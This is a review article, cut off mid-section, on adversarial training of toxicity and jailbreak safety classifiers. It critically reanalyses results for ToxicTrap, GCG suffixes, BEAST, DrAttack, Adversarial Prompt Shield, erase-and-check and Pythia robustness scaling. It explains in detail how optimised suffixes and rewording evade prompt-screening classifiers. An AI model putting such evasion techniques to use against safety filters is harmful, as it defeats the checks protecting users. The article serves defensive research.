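The comments came from Jigsaw, a collection that exists in several versions and that most later experiments also use. Kurita and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model, as a classifier. It caught 91.4% of the toxic comments in their original form and 60.4% in their altered form. Training on comments with the same kinds of noise raised the share of altered comments caught to 76.5%, recovering about half of the loss. On a smaller set of tweets, this training recovered only about a quarter of the loss. After the training, the F1 score on unaltered Jigsaw comments fell from 0.685 to 0.653.

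Kurita and colleagues warned in 2019 that this defence requires knowing which words attackers will disguise, and attackers can easily change their vocabulary. The experiment doesn't measure how much that matters, because the training and test noise came from the same list.

Kang, Miao and colleagues (2026) note in *ContiGuard* that a classifier trained on repeated letters ("iiiddioot") can still struggle with substituted digits ("id10t"). Their system trains on each new kind of disguise as it appears, though someone must first notice the disguise and label examples of it. To keep the classifier from forgetting older disguises, they store some earlier examples and penalise changes in how it represents them.

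### One attack or several

Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, trained on attacks that do query the classifier. Their attack, ToxicTrap, ranks the words of a toxic text by how much the classifier's score changes when each is deleted or masked. It then works down the ranking, trying synonyms and misspellings until the classifier labels the text benign. Checks on similarity and part of speech are meant to preserve the meaning.

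Bespalov and colleagues call training on examples from one attack AT1 and training on examples from several attacks AT2. In both, they train the classifier on clean data, attack it, add the resulting examples to the training set and train again. They don't update these examples as the classifier changes, but they run new attacks on the finished classifier. These are their results for a BERT classifier that labels tweets as hateful, offensive or neither.

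| Training | F1 on clean tweets | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 0.730 | 71.5–72.2% |
| AT1, words ranked by deletion | 0.740 | 22.0% |
| AT1, words ranked by masking | 0.738 | 11.2% |
| AT2, five other attacks | 0.685 | 6.1–8.3% |

The ranges cover tests with the two ranking methods. Two of the paper's tables list the 11.2% under different methods. The AT2 classifier had never trained on ToxicTrap, so Bespalov and colleagues describe its low rate as robustness to an unseen attack. But one of its five training attacks uses the same four character changes as ToxicTrap, and another draws synonyms from the same 20 nearest words. AT2 also trains on more adversarial examples than AT1, so either the variety of attacks or the number of examples could explain its advantage.

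AT2's lower F1 score also matters, because the attack success rate ignores texts that the classifier already gets wrong before the attack. AT2's average recall over the three classes fell from 0.710 to 0.641. After training, successful attacks changed 33% of the words in a tweet on average, up from 19%, so some of the altered tweets may no longer be offensive.

AT1 reduced attack success much less on Jigsaw, from 99.3% to 60.3% for a two-label classifier and from 98.8% to 71.7% for a six-label one, with practically no change in F1. This may be because Jigsaw comments are longer than tweets and so give an attacker more words to try, but Bespalov and colleagues did not test this explanation. They did not report AT2 on Jigsaw.

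### Altered texts with the wrong label

An automatic attack that gets a toxic comment past a classifier can also make the comment non-toxic. In a follow-up, *TaeBench*, members of the same group (Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues, 2024) ran 25 versions of six attacks and collected 936,742 altered texts that were supposed to be toxic. Human raters judged only 88.5% of a sample to be toxic. In one failure, the attack replaced "idiots" with "organisations" and "stupidity" with "achievements". The attacks also took a lot of computing time. Running 20 versions of ToxicTrap on the toxic comments in one Jigsaw test set took 29.9 hours on a single graphics card.

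Zhu and colleagues filtered the collection down to 264,672 texts, of which raters judged 94.2% toxic. They then compared training on filtered texts with training on the same number of unfiltered texts. The classifiers were DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and detoxify, a publicly available toxicity classifier. Misses are altered toxic texts that the classifier labelled harmless, and false alarms are altered harmless texts that it labelled toxic.

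| Texts added to training | DistilBERT misses | DistilBERT false alarms | detoxify misses | detoxify false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 56.4% | 54.3% | 1.6% |
| Toxic, unfiltered | 16.6% | 76.3% | 22.9% | 23.8% |
| Toxic, filtered | 14.6% | 75.1% | 23.3% | 23.0% |
| Toxic and harmless, filtered and balanced | 16.3% | 53.0% | 22.9% | 4.0% |

Filtering made hardly any difference, so having around one in ten labels wrong seems tolerable. Including altered harmless texts mattered much more. A classifier that sees altered text only with the label "toxic" can learn to treat odd wording itself as a sign of toxicity. The F1 score on ordinary comments changed by only about two points, so it would not have revealed the problem.

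The detoxify false alarm rates come from only 126 texts. The percentages match 2 false alarms with no added texts, 29 with filtered toxic texts and 5 with the balanced mix, though the fall from 29 to 5 is still far too large to be chance. The larger limitation is that Zhu and colleagues made all the test attacks against three other classifiers. Nobody made new attacks against the retrained classifiers, so the miss rates are probably too low.

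### One gradient step compared with completed attacks

None of these experiments included FGM. Two researchers trained the same classifiers on both kinds of example in work posted in September 2025 and extended in 2026. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, a later model with a similar design, on Jigsaw and on ToxiGen. ToxiGen is a set of machine-written hateful and harmless statements about minority groups.

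For their strong attack they used the method from Waghela, Sen and Rakshit (2024), *Enhancing Adversarial Text Attacks on BERT Models with Projected Gradient Descent*. It extends an older attack, BERT-Attack, which uses a copy of BERT to find words that would fit in a given position. The newer method adds PGD on the embeddings to guide the choice among these words. The attack therefore produces text made of real words, and a similarity check is supposed to keep the meaning close to the original.

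One training recipe applied FGM to the embeddings throughout training. The other mixed completed attacks into the training data, one for every three clean texts. The researchers measured adversarial accuracy, the share of attacked texts that a classifier labelled correctly. Undefended classifiers scored about 0.1%, because the test set contained only attacks that had already fooled them.

On ToxiGen, training on completed attacks was clearly better than training with FGM. BERT reached 45.3% adversarial accuracy with completed attacks and 35.0% with FGM, and RoBERTa reached 58.9% and 38.7%. Training on completed attacks reduced clean accuracy very little. If the undefended classifiers are assumed to have zero adversarial accuracy, FGM gave about 77% of the improvement that completed attacks gave for BERT and 66% for RoBERTa. The percentages are consistent with test sets of 512 texts for BERT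 and 450 for RoBERTa. At those sizes, the $z$ values are about 3.4 and 6.1, so both gaps are significant, at least before allowing for variation between training runs.

On Jigsaw, training on completed attacks lowered clean accuracy by 6 to 11 percentage points, and it left RoBERTa less robust than FGM did. The FGM classifiers scored 95% on clean comments, so a loss of that size from a similar starting point would leave 84% to 89%. For comparison, a classifier that labelled every comment harmless would score about 92% on Jigsaw comments in their natural proportions, because only 7.9% of them are toxic.

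Wrong labels may be part of the reason. An attack that starts from a harmless comment has to make the classifier label it toxic, and the easiest way to do that is to insert an actual insult. The altered comment would then enter the training data labeled "harmless". Zhu and colleagues' result suggests that some mislabeling is tolerable, but they tested this on altered toxic texts, where the error is that a text that is no longer toxic keeps the label "toxic".

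### The collapse of FGM on Jigsaw

FGM's good result for RoBERTa on Jigsaw lasted for one epoch. The table shows adversarial accuracy during FGM training.

| Epoch | BERT, Jigsaw | RoBERTa, Jigsaw | BERT, ToxiGen | RoBERTa, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.8% | 69.0% | 31.8% | 22.9% |
| 2 | 36.0% | 12.4% | 34.0% | 25.1% |
| 3 | 42.7% | 24.8% | 32.4% | 34.4% |
| 4 | 10.9% | 23–32% | 35.0% | 33.1% |
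| 5 | 6.0% | 23–32% | 33.6% | 37.3% |
| 6–10 | 11–20% | 23–32% | 31–34% | 34–39% |

Clean accuracy on Jigsaw stayed between about 93% and 95%, and the training loss kept falling. This looks like the catastrophic overfitting that Wong and colleagues saw when they trained image classifiers on one-step perturbations.

The researchers' headline figures for FGM come from the best epoch in each column. This choice makes the method look only slightly better on ToxiGen, where the later epochs are all similar, but it determines the result for RoBERTa on Jigsaw. There, a developer who saved the epoch with the best clean accuracy, without running an attack, would have happened to choose the same epoch, the first. For BERT on Jigsaw, the same rule would have picked epoch 2 and given 36.0% instead of 42.7%.

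The researchers attribute the collapse to a single attention head. Attention heads move information between the tokens of a text, and BERT has 144 of them in 12 layers. To find which heads an attack exploits, the researchers set the output of each head to zero in turn and measured the loss on attacked texts. On Jigsaw, one head in each model had a much larger effect than the others, in layer 9 for BERT and layer 6 for RoBERTa. On ToxiGen, the effect was spread over more heads. They argue that on Jigsaw the dominant head also dominates the gradient, so FGM's single step mostly targets that head, and training makes the classifier rely on it even more.

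This is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation across two datasets. A more direct test would be to switch off the head in a collapsed classifier and measure the classifier's accuracy again.

### Switching off the dominant head

The same finding suggested that leaving the dominant head switched off could serve as a defence without further training. The researchers chose the heads using half of the successful attacks and tested them on the other half.

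| Defence | BERT, Jigsaw | RoBERTa, Jigsaw | BERT, ToxiGen | RoBERTa, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGM, best epoch | 42.7% | 69.0% | 35.0% | 38.7% |
| One head off | 50.9% | 71.6% | 23.1% | 24.0% |
| Five heads off | 84.7% | 77.0% | 33.4% | 39.7% |

They conclude that switching off heads matches or beats adversarial training on Jigsaw, but that training on completed attacks does better on ToxiGen. With one head off, clean accuracy on Jigsaw fell by no more than 0.6 percentage points. How good this result is depends on the mix of toxic and harmless texts.

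On a test set that was half toxic, the same change cost 5 to 12 points. The researchers therefore repeated the test with two heads off and different shares of toxic text. For RoBERTa on Jigsaw, adversarial accuracy rose by 87.1 points when 10% of the attacked texts were toxic, but by only 9.9 points when 90% were. If $g_h$ is the gain on harmless texts and $g_t$ the gain on toxic ones, then

$$0.9\,g_h + 0.1\,g_t = 87.1, \qquad 0.1\,g_h + 0.9\,g_t = 9.9$$

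Solving for the two gains gives RoBERTa about 97 points on harmless texts and practically zero on toxic ones. Results for the intermediate mixes fit the same line. For BERT, the gains are about 74 points and zero. The same calculation for unperturbed comments shows that the share of toxic comments caught fell by about 41 points for RoBERTa and 21 for BERT.

On Jigsaw, switching off the heads mainly makes the classifier less willing to call anything toxic. This corrects errors on harmless comments that an attack had made look toxic, but does nothing for disguised toxic comments, which are mostly what a safety classifier needs protection against. The researchers describe these heads as detectors of the toxic class and report the growing losses, but the summary figures of 70 points gained and 0.6 lost give a very different impression. The effect is less one-sided on ToxiGen, where the calculation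 gives RoBERTa gains of about 26 points on harmless texts and 40 on toxic ones.

The adversarial training results on Jigsaw have the same weakness, because only a small minority of the saved attacks began as toxic comments. FGM's 69.0% for RoBERTa could come from real robustness or from a tendency to predict "harmless", and overall accuracy can't distinguish the two. RoBERTa's ToxiGen attacks were about 45% toxic, so the gap between 58.9% and 38.7% is the most trustworthy result in the comparison.

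### Saved attacks and fresh ones

Even that result probably comes from testing the trained classifiers on a fixed sample of saved attacks against the undefended ones. The researchers had saved 5,116 successful attacks on BERT and 4,496 on RoBERTa for ToxiGen, and 5,026 and 2,415 for Jigsaw. The adversarial accuracies in every epoch of FGM training match whole numbers of texts out of 512, 450, 503 and 242, about a tenth of each collection. New attacks on each trained classifier would be unlikely to produce those totals.

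This favours training on completed attacks, since its training examples came from the same attack as the test. It also inflates every score in the comparison. Attacks that succeed against one classifier often fail against another, so BERT retrained with only a different random seed would probably label some of the texts correctly. Even the collapsed FGM classifiers labelled between 6% and 32% of them correctly. The comparison has no control retrained on clean data alone, so it can't show how much of the 35.0% or 45.3% came from adversarial training.

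In the researchers' own tests, Llama Guard 2, an earlier 8-billion-parameter guard model from Meta with no adversarial training, looked robust to attacks made for other models, but most attacks run on it directly succeeded. The researchers first gave it the ToxiGen attacks that had fooled the smaller classifiers. Only 14.6% of those made for BERT and 8.3% of those made for RoBERTa turned a correct answer into a wrong one. When they ran the attack on Llama Guard 2 directly, it succeeded on 1,609 of 2,000 texts, or 80%. The model had labelled only 69.2% of clean ToxiGen texts correctly in another sample, so if the 2,000 included texts it already got wrong, the attack success rate is closer to 72%.

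## Adversarial Prompt Shield and training on random suffixes

To get a chatbot to answer a harmful request, an attacker can add a suffix of perhaps 20 tokens that looks like nonsense. GCG finds such suffixes by searching for tokens that make the chatbot more likely to start its answer with something like "Sure, here is". Classifiers that screen prompts often miss a harmful request with such a suffix, even when the attacker did not optimise the suffix against them.

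In *Robust Safety Classifier for Large Language Models*, Kim, Derakhshan and Harris (2023) measured how often harmful prompts succeeded against three open chatbots, each with about 7 billion parameters. A prompt succeeded if the classifier let it through and the chatbot then didn't refuse, so the success rates depend on the chatbot as well as the classifier. Without a classifier, the chatbot Vicuna responded to 3.1% of plain harmful requests and 90.8% of those with GCG suffixes. OpenAI's Moderation API lowered the second figure only to 84.6%, and Meta's BAD classifier, a 311-million-parameter model for dialogue safety, lowered it to 83.7%.

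Training a classifier on GCG suffixes would be slow. Kim, Derakhshan and Harris reported in the workshop paper *Robust Safety Classifier Against Jailbreaking Attacks* (2024) that generating one suffix for Vicuna took 98 seconds on a single graphics card. The datasets they drew on for training hold about 430,000 texts, so generating one suffix for each would take around 490 days. Their classifier, Adversarial Prompt Shield (APS), was an early test of whether suffixes that are much faster to generate would be enough.

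### How the BAND datasets are made

Kim and colleagues call their altered training sets Bot Adversarial Noisy Dialogue (BAND). The 2023 version has three kinds of random suffix: ten dictionary words, ten items that are each equally likely to be a word or a punctuation mark, and twenty such items. A program adds the suffix to a text, whether safe or unsafe, and keeps the text's label, without computing gradients or running a model.

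The 2024 version adds pseudo-attack suffixes made with a single altered round of GCG. The program puts 20 placeholder tokens after a harmful request and uses the chatbot's gradient to shortlist 256 replacements for each position. It then builds 256 candidate suffixes, each time replacing all 20 placeholders at once with random picks from their shortlists. It runs the chatbot on every candidate and keeps the seven that bring it closest to complying. Ordinary GCG changes one position per candidate, keeps the best candidate and recomputes the gradient, repeating this for up to 500 rounds.

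The table compares the time per suffix with the share of harmful requests that each chatbot answered when no classifier screened them.

| Suffix | Seconds per suffix | Vicuna | Falcon | Guanaco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | under 0.1 | 1.0% | 37.2% | 21.8% |
| Pseudo-attack | 1.75–2.50 | 0.6% | 44.2% | 17.3% |
| GCG | 61–102 | 25.0% | 44.9% | 35.6% |

Pseudo-attack suffixes are 25 to 56 times faster to make than GCG suffixes, but they work no better than random suffixes against Vicuna and Guanaco. This is probably because the gradient estimates the effect of replacing one token while the others stay the same, but the pseudo-attack replaces all 20 at once.

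Vicuna's 25.0% can't be compared with the 90.8% from the year before because the responses were judged differently. In 2023, Kim and colleagues counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success. When they checked 100 responses by hand, 27 of the labels were wrong. For the workshop paper, they used a trained judge.

### What the suffixes added in the 2023 experiment

Adversarial Prompt Shield (APS) is a version of DistilBERT with 66 million parameters, fine-tuned on Wikipedia comments and several sets of dialogues, many written to provoke chatbots. The 2023 experiment is more informative because it included a classifier trained without any suffixes and used AdvBench, the set of 520 harmful requests used in the attacks, only for testing.

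The architecture made little difference when APS and the BAD classifier were trained on the same data. On ordinary text, APS had an average F1 score of 69.3 and BAD had 72.3. With ten random words added to each text, APS fell to 43.5 and BAD to 39.6. Adding about 39,000 dialogues in which people had tried to get harmful answers from Anthropic's models raised APS to 77.1 on ordinary text, but only to 52.6 with the random words. Training on twenty-item suffixes as well raised the score with random words to 73.3 and lowered the score on ordinary text by about two points.

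The next table gives the share of requests with GCG suffixes that got past both the classifier and the chatbot. All four versions of APS were trained on the Anthropic dialogues.

| Classifier | Vicuna | Falcon | Guanaco |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.8% | 88.7% | 61.3% |
| APS, no suffixes | 67.0% | 51.7% | 43.5% |
| APS, ten words | 61.3% | 43.8% | 33.3% |
| APS, ten words or symbols | 48.5% | 38.5% | 26.3% |
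| APS, twenty words or symbols | 40.0% | 28.0% | 24.8% |

Kim and colleagues report a reduction of up to 60 percentage points, with Falcon falling from 88.7% to 28.0%. APS without suffixes accounts for 37 of those points, and the suffixes for 24. For Vicuna and Guanaco, the suffixes account for about half of the reduction. The gain from twenty-item suffixes would be statistically significant for every chatbot even with 100 prompts each ($z$ of at least 2.8), though this ignores variation between training runs. Plain words helped much less. For Vicuna, their effect is of borderline significance even if all 520 requests were used ($z$ ≈ 1.9).

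The average F1 score hides a serious cost. AdvBench contains only harmful requests, so a classifier can't raise false alarms on it, and its F1 score $F$ converts directly into the share of requests caught:

$$\text{share caught} = \frac{F}{2-F}$$

By this formula, APS trained without suffixes caught 86% of the plain requests, and APS trained on twenty-item suffixes caught 66%. Falcon responded to 22.0% of plain harmful requests with the second classifier in front of it, compared with 9.6% with the first. An attacker who left the suffix off would therefore do better against the classifier trained on suffixes than against the one trained without them.

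With ten random words added, the two classifiers caught nearly the same share of AdvBench requests, 64% and 65%. Training on random suffixes helped only against GCG suffixes. Of the GCG-suffixed requests that a chatbot would have answered, APS trained without suffixes let through 58% to 74%, depending on the chatbot, while APS trained with twenty-item suffixes let through 32% to 44%. A general tendency to call more requests harmful can't explain this improvement, because the classifier trained with suffixes flagged fewer plain requests.

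### Near-perfect scores in 2024

The workshop paper reports much better results. With APS trained on random suffixes, 1.3% to 1.9% of GCG attacks succeeded. None succeeded against APS trained partly on pseudo-attack suffixes, or against a classifier that Kim and colleagues trained on real GCG suffixes. Compared with having no classifier, training on random suffixes therefore gave 92% to 97% of the benefit of training on real ones, and average F1 on ordinary text fell by only about half a point.

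The right baseline, though, is a version of APS trained without suffixes, which this comparison doesn't include. This time, the training data also contained AdvBench requests, with seven suffixes each. The paper doesn't describe a split between training and test requests, but its percentages fit a test set of 312 requests, 60% of AdvBench, so the two may have been separate. The test would be easy even with a proper split. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) also fine-tuned DistilBERT on AdvBench requests, and it caught 100% of the harmful ones without an attack. Training on AdvBench requests could therefore explain much of the improvement since 2023.

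The perfect score for pseudo-attack suffixes could also come from a classifier treating this style of suffix as a sign of harm, much as Zhu and colleagues' toxicity classifiers came to treat odd wording as toxic. Kim and colleagues attached both the pseudo-attack suffixes and the real GCG suffixes only to AdvBench requests, all of which are harmful, so a classifier using this shortcut could get every example right. Checking for it would require attaching pseudo-attack or GCG suffixes to harmless requests and counting the false alarms. Kim and colleagues ran that kind of test only with random suffixes, which they had also attached to safe texts in training, and the average F1 score held up in that test.

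The paper describes APS as resilient to "unseen jailbreaking attacks". These were GCG suffixes, which the random-suffix classifier had never trained on. Kim and colleagues didn't test it on role-play, rewording or any other attack that doesn't add a suffix, and they acknowledge that BAND covers only suffixes.

### Why ignoring the end of a prompt can work

To the classifier, a suffix optimised against a chatbot is mostly odd text at the end of a prompt, because the optimisation used no information about the classifier. APS without suffix training was easily confused by odd text of any kind. On one set of deliberately tricky single messages, adding ten random words cut its F1 score from 82.2 to 30.2. Training the same classifier on random suffixes with unchanged labels rewards it for relying on the earlier part of the prompt, and this requires no search. The 2023 results support this explanation.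 GCG suffixes are 20 tokens long and usually contain punctuation, because the search starts from a row of exclamation marks. The random suffixes that most resembled them in length and punctuation helped most.

Kumar and colleagues get the same effect without needing the classifier to learn to ignore suffixes. Their procedure, erase-and-check, removes tokens from the end of a prompt one at a time, runs the classifier on the original and every shortened version, and blocks the prompt if any version looks harmful. If the classifier catches the plain request, no suffix up to the maximum length can hide it, however well optimised. Their DistilBERT classifier caught every AdvBench request in plain form, so with a limit of 20 tokens, erase-and-check is guaranteed to catch those requests with any suffix up to that length. It still labelled 98% of safe prompts correctly. Each prompt needs up to 21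 checks instead of one.

Both approaches depend on the attacker putting the extra text at the end. Erase-and-check would need around a thousand checks to cover a block of text inserted anywhere in a 50-token prompt. There is no particular reason to expect suffix training to protect against text inserted elsewhere in the prompt, or against text that reads naturally. *R²-Guard* (2024) reports that OpenAI's moderation model caught 64.5% of plain AdvBench requests and between 50% and 53% with various GCG suffixes. It caught 6.8% when an attack called AutoDAN rewrote the prompts using readable jailbreak text.

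### Suffixes optimised against the classifier

Kim and colleagues optimised all their GCG suffixes against Vicuna, Falcon or Guanaco, and none against APS, so their results don't measure its worst case. Suffixes optimised against the classifier itself can be much more effective. In *R²-Guard*'s tests, the first version of Meta's Llama Guard caught 82.4% of plain AdvBench requests, 71.1% with suffixes optimised against Vicuna, and 36.2% with suffixes optimised against Llama Guard.

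Small classifiers do even worse. When Kumar and colleagues ran GCG on their DistilBERT classifier, 12 tokens reduced detection from 100% to zero. *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2024) computed a separate 20-token suffix for each prompt and classifier. Ordinary fine-tuned versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT had labelled at least 99.6% of AdvBench test prompts correctly, but after the attack they caught none of the 120 harmful ones.

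APS might be more robust than these classifiers, since none of them had trained on random suffixes. But there is little reason to expect it to be very robust, because random sampling will hardly ever produce the suffixes that a search against the classifier would find. In a later experiment with classifiers built on Pythia language models, training on random tokens failed to reach the experimenters' robustness target.

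The right test, a full GCG search against APS, would also have needed fairly little compute. Most of the 98 seconds per suffix was spent running a 7-billion-parameter chatbot. APS has about a hundredth as many parameters, so the search might take no longer than the pseudo-attack did against Vicuna. GCG's heavy use of compute is a good reason not to train on its suffixes for large chatbots, but a much weaker reason for a classifier of this size.

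### When the test attack is the approximation

Adversarial Prompt Shield (APS) used approximate attacks in both training and testing. Training on approximate attacks may produce a weaker classifier, but a strong test will reveal the weakness. If the test attacks are also approximate, the weakness goes undetected, and the error always makes the classifier look more robust than it is.

The results for a recent classifier with no adversarial training depended heavily on the attack used to test it. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) uses a small embedding model to turn each prompt into 384 numbers, from which a conventional classifier computes a harm score between 0 and 1. At the default threshold of 0.25, it caught all 60 harmful prompts with GCG-style noise, which had an average score of 0.79. It caught none of the 60 prompts made with DrAttack, which had an average score of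 0.05. DrAttack breaks up a harmful request and hides the parts in a harmless-looking frame, such as a research question.

Ahmed and colleagues explain that the harmful request dominates the embedding, while the noise adds little meaning. This is plausible for arbitrary noise, because the embedding averages over all the tokens in the prompt. But a suffix chosen to shift that average might still succeed. Ahmed and colleagues don't describe how they made the GCG-style prompts, and they acknowledge that they didn't test an attacker who knows the embedding model or the classifier. The 60 detections therefore provide evidence about noise, but very little about optimised suffixes.

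Ahmed and colleagues recommend a threshold of 0.03 when DrAttack prompts are likely, and report that it catches all 60 DrAttack prompts with no false alarms on 2,000 harmless ones. These figures are hard to reconcile with others in the paper. They also report that most of the DrAttack prompts scored between 0.019 and 0.023, which is below the new threshold. They give 0.027 as the highest score for any harmless test prompt, but a precision of 95.2% at the 0.25 threshold means that some harmless prompts must have scored above 0.25. Until someone resolves these discrepancies, the lower threshold is not a dependable fix. They also chose it after seeing the attack's scores, which a developer facing a new kind of rewording would not have.

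## Pythia classifiers trained on optimised or random tokens

Researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, trained classifiers of many sizes, some on optimised suffixes and others on random ones. They then tested the classifiers with suffixes optimised against them, which Kim and colleagues had not done. *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* (Howe, Zajac and colleagues, 2024) reported the first results, and an expanded version followed in 2025 as *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. The expanded version reversed the conclusion about which models benefit from training on random tokens, probably partly because the test attack was stronger.

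### Tasks and models

The classifiers come from Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. All of them were trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so differences in the data don't confound comparisons between sizes. Howe and colleagues replaced the layer that predicts the next token with a new one that chooses between two labels, then fine-tuned each model on up to 20,000 examples per task. The resulting classifiers have 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. Some experiments also used the Qwen Team's Qwen2.5 models.

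| Task | What the classifier decides |
|---|---|
| Spam | Whether an email is spam |
| IMDB | Whether a film review is positive or negative |
| PasswordMatch | Whether two passwords are identical |
| WordLength | Which of two words is longer |
| Helpful | In which of two conversations the chatbot is more helpful |
| Harmless | In which of two conversations the chatbot is more harmless |

Adding a few tokens to the end of an email or a review is unlikely to change its correct label, and Howe and colleagues checked a random sample by hand. The instructions for the two word-puzzle tasks are to ignore anything after the last word, so added text can't change the correct answer. Optimised tokens sometimes have meaning, though. One attack inserted a string containing both "badly" and "masterpiece" into a glowing review of *Mr. Bean*, although the review as a whole was still clearly positive.

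Larger models tended to resist attacks better before any adversarial training, but the trend was noisy. In the 2024 version, fine-tuning from a slightly earlier pre-training checkpoint could change robustness as much as a tenfold difference in size did.

### RandomToken, GCG and BEAST

RandomToken is the simplest of the three attacks. It draws ten tokens uniformly from the model's vocabulary, adds them to the end of the text and runs the classifier. If the label is still correct, it throws all ten away and draws again, until a set works or the budget runs out. If a fraction $p$ of all ten-token suffixes would fool the classifier on a given text, then $T$ draws find one with probability

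$$1-(1-p)^T$$

With 2,048 draws, RandomToken has an 87% chance of finding a working suffix if one in a thousand works, 19% if one in ten thousand does and 2% if one in a hundred thousand does. It will therefore usually miss rare weaknesses.

GCG also uses ten tokens here. In each iteration, it uses gradients to shortlist 256 replacements for each position, giving 2,560 possible single-token changes. It then tests a random 128 of these on the classifier and keeps the one that most increases the loss. Because each iteration builds on the last, GCG can reach suffixes that independent draws would almost never produce.

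BEAST builds a suffix one token at a time without using gradients. At each step, it extends the suffix with tokens that a language model predicts are likely to come next, tests the results on the classifier, and keeps the best few. Howe and colleagues kept seven at each step and stopped at 25 tokens, which made the attack faster but weaker than the original. They took the candidate tokens from the smallest model in each family. One resulting suffix begins with "Talk to me seriously" and then breaks down into word fragments.

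BEAST prefers likely tokens, so a filter that blocks improbable text would often miss its attacks. Howe and colleagues measured how improbable the least likely ten-token stretch was in each of 21 texts, before and after the attack. BEAST raised this measure in only two.

### The training loop

Adversarial training starts from the fine-tuned classifier and proceeds in rounds. In each round of the 2025 experiments, the program attacks 200 examples from the clean training set and adds the results, with their correct labels, to a growing pool. It then trains the classifier on 1,000 examples from the pool and the clean data. Of these, 200 come from the pool in the first round, 400 in the second, 600 in the third and 800 from the fourth round on.

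Once the pool holds more than 800 examples, the program ranks them by how recent they are and by how high their loss is, averages the two ranks into $r_i$, and samples with weights proportional to $e^{0.005\,r_i}$. An example about 140 places lower in the ranking is half as likely to enter the next round. This sampling favours attacks on recent versions of the classifier, which avoids most of the problem with saved examples that Gilmer and colleagues described.

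The attack also gets stronger. With a fixed strength, it would soon find hardly any errors to learn from. In round $r$ of $R$, the number of iterations is

$$k = k_{\text{start}} + \frac{r}{R}\left(k_{\text{end}} - k_{\text{start}}\right)$$

During training, the GCG attack goes from 8 iterations to 64, and RandomToken from 1,024 draws to 2,048. A model with a billion parameters trains for eight rounds, so its GCG attack gains seven iterations per round. Smaller models train for more rounds and larger ones for fewer, so total compute is roughly similar across sizes.

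The search for suffixes takes most of the compute in each round. Training on 1,000 examples takes about as much compute as running the classifier 3,000 times, because a backward pass takes about twice as much as a forward pass. Attacking 200 examples with GCG requires running the classifier between about 200,000 and 1.6 million times. The real gap is smaller, since the program can store its computations for the unchanged part of a text and reprocess only the suffix, but a more efficient search would still save most of the compute.

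### What training on GCG achieved

On several tasks, GCG's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds of adversarial training. The tests were adaptive, since Howe and colleagues ran GCG afresh against each saved classifier, for 128 iterations, twice as many as in the last round of training. Accuracy on clean data stayed the same or improved. The baseline was the classifier before adversarial training, so the extra training steps may explain some of the drop, but it is too large for them to plausibly explain all of it.

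*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reanalysed the public data from these experiments to find how the compute needed for robustness depends on model size. Canale registered the method and analysis code before looking at the results. The target was a GCG success rate of 10% or less that also held at the next tested checkpoint, with clean accuracy within two points of its starting value.

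All 16 Spam runs reached the target. They covered eight sizes from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, with two random seeds for each. Canale fitted a power law to the compute $B$ that a model with $N$ parameters needed, including the search for suffixes:

$$B \propto N^{0.60}$$

A model ten times larger needs about four times as much compute to reach the target. The 95% interval for the exponent is 0.42 to 0.78, which means 2.6 to 6 times as much compute. The number of training examples needed falls as $N^{-0.42}$. The largest model needs about 33 times the compute of the smallest, but only about a twelfth of the examples.

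Howe and colleagues conclude that larger models use adversarial training data more efficiently and compute less efficiently. Canale classifies the same trend as one where scaling helps. They differ in what they compare the compute with. Pre-training compute for these models grows in proportion to model size. The extra compute needed for robustness also grows, but more slowly, so it falls from about 0.3% of pre-training compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

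| Task | Exponent for compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 |
| IMDB | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 |
| PasswordMatch | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 |
| WordLength | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 |

These exponents could be too low. Small models train for up to 60 rounds, so the attack strengthens slowly and many rounds may use suffixes that barely improve the model. This would make small models appear to need more training than they do and flatten the trend. The four smallest models all had the same number of rounds, but the exponent for those alone is 0.25, and its interval, from −0.37 to 0.87, is too wide to show whether the other exponents are too low.

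Needing fewer examples matters most when examples are scarce. Howe, Zając and colleagues pointed out in *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024) that this happens when people write the attacks by hand, and that a larger model then has a considerable advantage.

### What training on random tokens achieved

Canale applied the same 10% target to classifiers trained on RandomToken suffixes, again testing them with GCG. No checkpoint of any size reached the target on any of the four tasks, each of which had 17 to 24 runs. The lowest GCG success rates were between 15% and 35%.

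The classifiers did improve, however. Small models started with GCG success rates above 95%, and training on random tokens brought them below 75%. Larger models gained less. Suppose a small model starts at 95%, reaches 75% with RandomToken training and would have reached 10% with GCG training. The cheap attack then delivered

$$\frac{95-75}{95-10} \approx 24\%$$

of the strong attack's benefit. The best runs must have done better than this. A drop from 95% to 15% would be 94% of the benefit, and a drop from 95% to 35% would be 71%. But those runs may come from larger models that were harder to attack to begin with. If such a model started at 60%, then reaching 35% would be only half of the benefit. The share therefore depends heavily on the model, and the best case is a poor guide to the typical one.

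The failure to reach 10% is unlikely to be due to chance. The lowest rate at any checkpoint was 15%, which is clearly above the 10% target with 500 test examples ($z$ ≈ 3.7). Because that rate was the lowest of many, a new test of the same classifier would probably give a higher one.

The formula for RandomToken suggests an explanation. Training removes the common weaknesses first. Once fewer than one suffix in ten thousand fools the classifier, most searches with 2,048 draws fail, and the program adds the last random suffix to the pool even though the classifier already handles it. GCG can still find the rare suffixes that fool the classifier because it follows the gradient towards them, so training on GCG suffixes shows the classifier those cases.

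This also strengthens the doubts about Adversarial Prompt Shield, which used random suffixes without checking whether they fooled the classifier. RandomToken tries a thousand or more random suffixes and keeps one that fools the classifier, so its training examples should be harder. Training on them was still not enough to defend against an attack optimised on the classifier itself.

### Whether the two recipes had equal compute

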